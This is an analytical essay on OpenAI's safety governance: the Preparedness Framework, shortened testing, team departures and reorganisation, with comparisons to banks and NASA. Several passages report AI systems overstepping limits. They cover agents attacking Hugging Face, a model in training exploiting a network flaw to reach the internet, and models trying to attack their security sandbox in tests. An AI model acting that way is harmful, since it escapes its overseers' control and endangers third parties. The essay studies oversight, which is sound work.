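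Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. On his account, people who stay may also drift towards the majority, which would add to the effect of the departures. He had left himself, though, and was judging those who stayed. Goldman also cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who thought that fears of AI threatening humanity were overhyped. Losing the most worried staff makes a group less worried on average whether or not these researchers were right. If they were, the change would have made the group's judgement more accurate.

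It is harder to tell whether the people who left OpenAI were the most worried. Salib argues that their exits were a warning. In his view, OpenAI offered the best chance of making AI safe because it had the best models to study and plenty of money, so a researcher who feared AI would leave only if the company had abandoned the effort. He considers the possibility that safety work had become obsolete, but answers that in that case Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

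That answer is good, but the main argument has a gap, because people could leave OpenAI without giving up their research. Within days of Salib's writing on 22 May 2024, Leike had joined Anthropic to continue the same work. Not every departure fits the argument, either. Brundage recommended working at OpenAI, particularly on safety and security. Sutskever wrote as he left that he was confident the company would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024), although people leaving at that time had financial reasons to be polite. One of Axios' unnamed sources described the executive exits of 2026, including the head of safety's, as an overdue clearing out of underperformers. The selection effect is plausible for 2024 because Leike and Kokotajlo said plainly that they were worried, but two outspoken people aren't enough to establish the pattern for everyone else.

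An employer can also produce the effect by choosing whom to dismiss, which is one reason the dismissals of October 2026 are so contentious.

### Expertise that goes elsewhere

Safety researchers who leave OpenAI can still contribute to AI safety, including by checking developers from outside. Beth Barnes, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, founded METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack in 2026. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI safety researcher, became chief scientist at its British counterpart. All three had left OpenAI years before the superalignment team ended, so their later work isn't evidence that dissolving a safety team does any good.

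Brundage made this case for himself. He thought policymakers needed to act faster but tended to dismiss such warnings from the industry as hype. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of AI developers. According to Meyer, OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models when he left, but he hesitated because accepting could compromise his independence, or at least the appearance of it.

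He also admitted that he would lose access to some information, and he thought the case for working outside was stronger for policy research than for safety and security work. That seems right, because someone who knows how to write a good audit rule can use that knowledge anywhere. A researcher who studies how a particular unreleased model misbehaves can no longer run experiments on it after leaving, and what they know goes out of date with the next model.

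People also join OpenAI from other organizations. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, as Constantin notes, and Tomek Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI. But several of the best-known superalignment researchers went to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic's research can make OpenAI's models safer only if Anthropic publishes it and someone at OpenAI has the time and compute to use it.

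## Who tests models for dangerous capabilities and who can stop a release

OpenAI's safety staff can find that a new model is dangerous and advise against releasing it, but they cannot stop the release. Under the company's written rules, only the chief executive, someone he designates, or the board can do that. Staff still have a lot of influence because they choose the tests and interpret the results.

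### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets the rules for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It counts as Critical if it could create a new kind of risk. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

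Before releasing a model that might cross one of these thresholds, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. They must test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They must also decide beforehand which scores would suggest that it has crossed a threshold. The framework doesn't say where to set those scores or how long to keep testing. A high score doesn't determine the rating, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

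The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs longer study. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't define that phrase numerically, so the group's judgment depends on who its members are.

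OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms. A member who keeps recommending delays must therefore be reappointed by the executives whose launches they delayed. The framework describes the members as OpenAI leaders, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls them "internal safety leaders". A group of only safety leaders would probably give different advice from one that included the heads of product teams.

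OpenAI's chief executive or his designate makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. He can reject the group's advice or decide without it, because the framework does not allow the group to "filibuster". OpenAI has to record the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Employees could therefore learn that he had overruled the group, but the public would depend on what the company chose to publish.

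Last, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. The framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a launch, so a release goes ahead unless someone on the board objects in time.

### What OpenAI rewrote

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, made the Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations, keeping a scorecard of risks, looking for unforeseen dangers and sending a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. The 2025 version refers to the people who develop the tests only as "our team", and its list of responsibilities covers the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee. OpenAI could therefore rearrange or even end the Preparedness team in 2026 without changing the framework.

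| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | The Preparedness team, by name | "Our team" |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | For each covered release, to the advisory group |
| Condition for release | Risk of medium or lower once safeguards are in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
| Tests during training | Include one whenever effective compute more than doubles | If OpenAI's forecasts justify them |
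| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and can arrange them |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | No longer a priority |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Handled under other policies |

The condition for release changed most. Under the 2023 rules, staff repeated the same tests after adding safeguards, and the model could be released only if its score came down to medium. OpenAI called this approach flawed in 2025, with good reason, because a model trained to refuse may score low in a test and still help a user who finds a way around the refusals. Assessing how robust each safeguard is is probably better, but outsiders will find the results harder to check than a score.

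OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in how it ran the process. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends them as a scale that helped people think about how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, as Goldman and Kahn reported a day later in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions across society. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

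Some changes made the rules stricter. In 2023, one of the two ways a model could reach Critical for cyber risk was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowers this threshold to doing so in many well-protected critical systems. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for such a model.

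In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and EU law. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It also brings manipulation back as a risk, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The same people still make that decision by "holistic judgment", so the legal duties mostly affect what OpenAI must write down about it.

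An early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, warned that the 2023 version relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming its measurements. The warning applies even more to the 2025 version, because its standard, "sufficiently minimize", is harder to measure than the earlier "medium".

### Shorter tests and late system cards

Neither version sets a minimum testing time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one of the first big models under the 2023 rules, on 13 May 2024. On 12 July the Washington Post reported, citing three unnamed people, that safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that the tests took one week, which he considered enough, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". A spokeswoman, Lindsey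 Held, said that OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, by contrast, the company says that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. The two accounts can both be true, because the outsiders were looking for many kinds of faults in successive versions, while the Preparedness tests measured catastrophic capabilities. But a week for the Preparedness tests left hardly any time to respond to a bad result.

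Rushed testing may have affected GPT-4o's risk rating. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had nine days and incomplete data to test the model, and that a later analysis found it more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card, published on 8 August, rates its persuasion risk as medium, the highest level at which OpenAI's 2023 rules permitted release. Either the later analysis contradicted the published rating or the newspaper's sources meant a different standard.

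On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had previously taken months. Its eight sources included people who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent six months evaluating. One of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into that period. Some testers of a new model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When o3 came out on 16 April, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

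Automated tests can do overnight work that once took people weeks, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but it is less likely to find a danger that appears only after weeks of trying. The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests is strong, since the company gave a reason for it and did not deny it, but nobody outside the company can say what the shorter tests missed.

The framework of 15 April 2025 came out the same week. In it, OpenAI explained that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. Here the written rules followed a change the company had already made, as the executive hypothesis predicts.

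OpenAI also published system cards late. GPT-4o's appeared 87 days after the launch. The company released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its card on 25 February. OpenAI said in the card that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch, so the testing was not necessarily late, but people used the product for 23 days before outsiders could read the results.

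OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. In the framework it published the next day, OpenAI promises test results for "major deployments" but does not define the term. The Safety Advisory Group can decide doubtful cases about which models the framework covers. Whether the public gets a report can therefore depend on what a few people at OpenAI consider a frontier model.

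### Who led the Preparedness team, and whether it still exists

| Period | Head of the Preparedness team |
|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 to about April 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng |
| About April 2025 to February 2026 | No permanent head; Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group, which oversaw the work |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |

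OpenAI kept applying its rules during the roughly ten months when the team had no permanent head. In July 2025, it treated a model as High for biological risk for the first time, as a precaution. This favours the rules hypothesis, though the people who ran the tests were still there.

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Dent reported in *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* (2026) that the company described this as "streamlining" ahead of a stock market listing. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

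An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The dispute is therefore only about whether the senior people who now lead work on different risks still form a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin, who repeated it, added OpenAI's denial and admitted she should have asked the company for comment first. The other articles also rely on the Financial Times, so they aren't independent evidence that the team ended.

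OpenAI's own description makes its denial look rather weak. It names Jain, who is responsible for all of the company's safety systems, but nobody below her who leads Preparedness as a whole. Unless OpenAI has appointed a successor to Scandinaro or still gives the group its own budget, the team exists only in name.

The difference matters because some dangers span more than one risk area. The 2025 framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods could get past OpenAI's monitoring and undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A biological risk team could rate its safeguards as adequate without knowing that the cyber team had just found a way around them. Jain could connect their findings, but she also runs the rest of the safety work.

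### Pauses, a Critical rating and a shelved release

Soon after the team's reported end, OpenAI acted more cautiously than it had in 2024 or 2025, though its first measures came earlier. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later let some work resume under tighter controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

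On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical cyber risk rating for Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it meant to release. It was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Mia Glaese, who had run the company's merged research and safety organisation since July, told reporters that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the workloads met the new requirements.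 The large run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. This testing for dangerous capabilities was much more thorough than one week of tests in 2024.

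OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. Customers in a special access programme got it first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber capabilities, and that OpenAI acknowledged this limit would also block some legitimate defensive work.

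OpenAI's written rule required it to halt Astra's development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It followed the rule only in part, continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but it announced a rewrite only on 18 August, after Astra had neared the threshold, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra by the cyber threshold of April 2025. It explained in a blog post what safeguards such a model needed and, in the same post, declared Astra's sufficient.

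Its evidence for this was encouraging but limited. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for Sol, and further filters were meant to catch what got through. Staff also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Staff ran these tests without the usual safeguards. The tests closely resembled the Hugging Face attack, so they are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation nobody had thought to simulate.

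On 20 September a research model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed on 18 November that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

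### Why the company became more careful

Heidecke left in July, and the Preparedness team lost its head at the end of the month, if the Financial Times is right. Within weeks, OpenAI gave a model its highest risk rating for the first time and delayed work that mattered to its business. This is evidence against the simplest version of the staff hypothesis, which predicts that testing for dangerous capabilities should have become weaker. A modified version could still hold, because the Astra result came about a week after the reported split, too soon for a reorganisation to have much effect, and the testers and their tools were mostly still there. The episode suggests that, at least in the short term, a team's place in the hierarchy matters less than whether its people keep working on the same problem.

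OpenAI's written rules explain the Critical rating well. The threshold existed before Astra, and the 2025 revision had made it somewhat easier to reach. Without the framework, OpenAI might have described the same results as strong progress in cyber defence and released the model on schedule. The rules also help explain the extra restrictions on Astra. OpenAI extended monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools on 7 August, when it decided that the model might be Critical.

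But OpenAI also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools by models at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated only High, and it restricted its research clusters before it had the Astra results. The July attack explains both decisions, which the Critical rule cannot do. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored the internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or use in which a model had tools. The 2025 framework already required safeguards against misaligned models for large-scale internal use of models rated High for cyber risk. OpenAI's staff and leaders had decided how much monitoring that required, and the attack gave them strong evidence that they had required too little.

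OpenAI says the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the attack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The statement alone is weak evidence, because companies like to present their reforms as foresight. The Astra results do support it, since they would have required some response even without the attack on Hugging Face. The attack still looks like the best explanation for the extent and timing of the caution, but the written threshold explains much of what OpenAI did about Astra in particular.

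The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for staff influence. Someone tested whether the model stayed within its limits and reported a bad result, and the company gave up a planned launch. The 2025 framework mentions following instructions only as one possible safeguard and sets no pass mark for it, so people had to decide that the result was not good enough. They did so after the incident of 20 September, when executives were probably more willing to listen than they had been before the GPT-4o launch. The chief executive had the final say in both cases, but only in 2026 had the company's models recently attacked another company.

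In November OpenAI said it now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before it went to customers. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Four outside organisations have begun to examine related evidence, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The new process checks models much earlier than the 2023 and 2025 rules usually did. But OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The process will be easier to judge once a profitable model gets a doubtful result at a time when nothing has recently gone wrong.

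## Separate safety teams or safety merged into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who was also responsible for research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would involve safety staff in decisions earlier. The risk is that they now answer to someone whose projects they may have to criticise. Evidence from banks and NASA suggests that people who judge risks need some independence from people who take them, though this evidence is weaker than it first appears and some of it supports Chen's argument.

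### What a reporting line controls

A safety team's manager usually decides how many people it can hire and how much compute it gets. This can matter a lot, as it did when the superalignment team's requests for chips were refused.

Managers also influence promotions and bonuses. A tester who does the job perfectly may delay a launch by a week, and a manager with a launch date to meet may hold that against them at the next performance review. The tester can guess this without being threatened.

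Managers also filter the information that reaches the chief executive. Suppose testers raise 20 concerns about a model, and each manager passes on half of what they hear. The chief executive hears about ten concerns if there is one manager in between, but only two or three if there are three managers. Much of this filtering is useful, since the chief executive couldn't deal with every odd test result. But a manager who is also responsible for the training schedule may be tempted to drop the concerns that would disrupt it.

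When two teams disagree, the decision normally goes to the lowest manager they both report to. If that is the chief executive, resolving disputes is slow, but the chief executive knows they exist. A vice president can settle the same dispute in an afternoon, but the chief executive may never hear of it.

Under OpenAI's written rules, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results no matter who manages the testers, which limits how much the reporting line affects releases. But the group can only review tests that the testers had enough time, staff and chips to run.

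### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 10 July 2026 Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told staff he was leaving. Heidecke joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst. According to Stan, his work covered alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards, a training method in which one model grades another's answers against written rules.

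He left after a reorganisation that Chen explained in a memo to staff. Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already a vice president of research and the head of alignment. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

Heidecke's role survived, and OpenAI began looking for a permanent successor, although Engadget described the change as an executive replacing the role. The clearest change was in the chain of managers above the role.

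| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Heidecke | Jain (interim) |
| That person's manager | Unclear | Glaese |
| Lowest manager over both safety systems and alignment research | Probably Chen or Sam Altman | Glaese |
| Final decision on a release | Altman or his designate | Altman or his designate |

Zeff doesn't name Heidecke's former manager, so it is hard to tell how far the reorganisation moved the job down the hierarchy. Stan writes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If so, Heidecke may already have reported to someone in research, which would make the change smaller than it sounded. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article. That puts at least two managers between Jain and Altman.

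Chen justified the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. A merger is a reasonable response to that problem, but faster releases could also justify a more independent safety team, because the company might need people who are better able to slow it down. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* considers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to cut safety procedures to launch products faster, and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for it.

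The leadership of OpenAI's product teams, the usual other party in a launch dispute, also changed that week. Fidji Simo, who ran product deployment, stepped down after a long medical leave. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had been leading the product teams in her absence. He kept that role and also took over sales strategy. An interim head of safety systems would probably struggle to win an argument about a launch date against a cofounder with that much responsibility. Glaese had a better chance, especially with Chen's support, which is an argument for the merger that its critics tend to miss.

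Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July 2026, according to Axios. In 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" of safety under that group. If she still chaired it when she left, OpenAI changed both the reporting line and the head of the main check outside that line within a few weeks.

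OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, the day after Zeff's article appeared. In August Axios mentioned the attack in the same sentence as a "messy reorganization" of the alignment teams, but the order of events doesn't support blaming the reorganisation for the attack. OpenAI must have trained the models before the merger, and it had presumably designed most of the test environment and its monitoring by then too. Heidecke hadn't left yet either, if aidatumpoint is right that he was staying until the end of July. The reorganisation might have distracted someone who would have noticed the attack sooner, but no one has produced evidence of that. If the attack is evidence about structure at all, it counts slightly against the old structure, since OpenAI made most of the relevant decisions under it.

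### Influence, access and independent judgement

Researchers shape much of a model's behaviour during training, so safety staff can change more of it if they get involved early. Suppose training takes four months and a flaw in the rewards becomes visible after the first month. A safety researcher on the training team can correct the rewards for the remaining three months. A separate tester who finds the flaw a week before launch has to ask the company to repeat much of the training, and the company has a strong reason to add a filter instead.

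OpenAI could give safety staff this early role without giving them the same boss as the researchers. Its 2023 framework already required tests during training, regardless of who managed the testers. I think this is a good but incomplete reply. Required tests give safety staff results, but the most useful information may come up in a conversation about next week's training run, and people are more likely to have that conversation with someone on their own team.

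A merger also makes it easier for safety researchers to get access to unreleased models and the chips to run them. A separate team has to ask for these, while an executive in charge of both research and safety can assign them. The same executive can also take them away, and no equally senior safety executive would be there to object.

A merged team avoids a hand-over, in which one group has to explain a model to another and inevitably leaves things out. Hand-overs also take time, which matters more when a company launches models every few weeks. But explaining a result to someone who hasn't spent months on the project can expose weak reasoning, so merging the teams can also remove a useful check.

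The main argument for separation is that people who have worked on a model for months want it to succeed. If it fails a test, they may be too quick to blame the test. A tester with a different boss has less reason to do so and less to fear from reporting the failure.

A separate reporting line removes one source of pressure on testers, but it doesn't make them neutral. At OpenAI, they would still work for the same company and ultimately the same chief executive, and if they hold shares, they also profit from successful launches. Separate testers can also become so cautious that researchers stop listening to them.

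Separation can also make one senior person responsible for all of safety and nothing else. Heidecke came close to having that job. Glaese divides her attention between safety and research, and in a busy month she may spend most of it on whichever has the nearest deadline. Soon afterwards, OpenAI split its Preparedness work by subject, which increased the need for someone to connect the different risks. However, Glaese knows both what the company plans to train next and what its testers have found, and Jain still works on safety full-time.

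People who design rewards and safeguards need to be close to training, while people who judge whether the safeguards work need some distance from it. Heidecke's remit included both jobs, so the old structure wasn't fully independent either, because his staff could end up testing safeguards he was responsible for. A developer could merge the design of safeguards into research and have the testers report to someone else, but OpenAI put both under Glaese.

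### Risk officers in banks

Banks have a similar conflict of interest. A chief risk officer is supposed to restrain traders and lenders, who can earn large bonuses from risks that look profitable for years before they cause a disaster. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which banks had taken too much risk, so researchers could check how those banks had organised their risk staff beforehand.

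Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether it had an independent director with finance experience, and whether it met more often than average.

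Their main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

In the simplest comparison, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. Comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as a cautious tradition, raised the figure to 13.2%. These are percentages of the average, so a typical bad day would bring a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The difference is modest on one day but could matter a lot to a bank that is close to failing.

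The same pattern held during the financial crisis, when banks that had stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this link disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the largest banks holding a disproportionate share of them.

A bank's culture might explain both how strong its risk management is and how much risk it takes. Ellul and Yerramilli take this possibility seriously, and some of their evidence supports it. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. These banks seem to have kept their appetite for risk rather than learned from the crisis.

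To get closer to a causal effect, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. A sudden change in one bank's attitude is therefore a less likely explanation, but banks of similar size also share regulators and lines of business, so other causes are still possible.

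They also tried to separate the risk officer's power, measured by relative pay, from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to better board oversight, and higher profits to a more powerful risk officer. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, only the risk officer's power was significantly linked to tail risk, and that link disappeared when they compared each bank with itself over time. Their results therefore support strong risk management as a whole but don't show whether staff or the board contributed more.

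None of the six parts of their score measured the reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) did examine it, at 85 mostly large American banks. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. Most banks at the time had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

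They compared shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in this group lost 26% of its value. The table gives their estimates for the reporting lines and for several features of the board and management, adjusted for differences such as size and capital. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published statistics.

| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Difference in return (percentage points) | 95% interval |
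|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | +24 | +7 to +41 |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | −28 | −55 to about 0 |
| Risk officer sits on the executive board | −4 | −17 to +9 |
| Board has a separate risk committee | −31 | −54 to −7 |
| Each yearly meeting of that committee | +5 | +1 to +9 |
| Ten percentage points more independent directors | About 0 | −10 to +9 |

The difference between the two reporting lines, about 52 points, is too large to be a plausible effect of the reporting line alone. It would mean that an average bank could have avoided a large part of its losses by having its risk officer report to the board instead of the chief executive. With only 13 banks in the two groups, one or two unusual cases could account for much of the gap, and cautious banks may have been more likely to let their risk officer report to the board in the first place. Aebi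 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for such hidden differences.

The direction of the result is more informative than its size. Banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse than those whose risk officers reported to a chief financial officer, the opposite of what we would expect if risk officers simply needed a high rank. A seat on the executive board also made no detectable difference to returns. This suggests that a route around the chief executive helped, although the evidence is tentative because there were only six banks.

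The committee figures support the same conclusion. Having a separate risk committee that never met was associated with returns 31 points lower than having no committee, and each meeting per year offset about five of those points. By this estimate, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before the bank did better than one without a committee, but the average was about four. This suggests that a bank gained little from having a committee unless the committee was active.

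The risk officer's reporting line predicted returns better than the board's independence did. This is only partial evidence for the staff hypothesis, because reporting to the board is a right that the board has to grant and use, which makes the arrangement partly formal governance.

### NASA's safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

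NASA had repeatedly tried to make its safety staff more independent. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required NASA to create separate safety offices, but the programmes they oversaw helped to fund them. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but gave its head no such authority, and in 1990 government auditors reported that local safety offices still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. NASA had not centralised the funding by the time the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003.

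For decades, NASA had safety offices that were separate on its organisation chart but had no independent funding or power to stop a flight. OpenAI could make the same mistake if it separated its safety team from research again but left research executives in control of the team's budget.

NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff had often accepted serious risks without adequate analysis and had stayed largely silent about foam strikes. They were allowed to speak up, but lacked the resources or authority to do so effectively.

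Staff losses made this worse. NASA cut the shuttle programme's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Graham Warwick's account of the board's findings. In 1996 it began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced ones took over management roles, and NASA gave up tens of thousands of its own inspection points. An advisory panel reviewed the new contract that November and found no unacceptable increase in risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough and that cost cutting was weakening its ability to manage risk.

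The NASA case is fairly good evidence that losing experienced staff can slowly weaken safety work while the formal process continues and outside reviewers see nothing wrong. It doesn't show how much each departure mattered, because NASA cut its budget and changed its contractors and inspections at the same time.

One of the board's findings supports the case for merging. During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle. The board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise, but it had an unclear mandate and little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The board considered this lack of contact the most compelling reason for the poor communication, which left the engineers with no reliable way to get their separate view of the problem taken into account.

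The board recommended an independent engineering body to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte telling reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". In its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, the board also called for an independent safety organisation with direct authority over all levels of safety oversight. A task force had suggested in 2002 that an independent safety office should hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that such an office should be able to stop a launch.

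Investigators drew these conclusions from one agency, already knowing that Columbia had been lost. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, under much the same safety structure. If the foam had missed Columbia's wing, that structure might have seemed adequate for years longer. The investigation explains well how weak safety offices can fail, but it can't show how much a stronger one would have reduced the risk.

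### From banks and spacecraft to AI developers

A bank's risk officer can be effective partly because executives know that a regulator can demand the same information and penalise the bank for ignoring it. OpenAI has had some legal duties in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, but it is supervised far less closely than a large bank. The same reporting line might therefore be less effective at an AI developer, where a safety head who loses an argument has fewer powerful allies.

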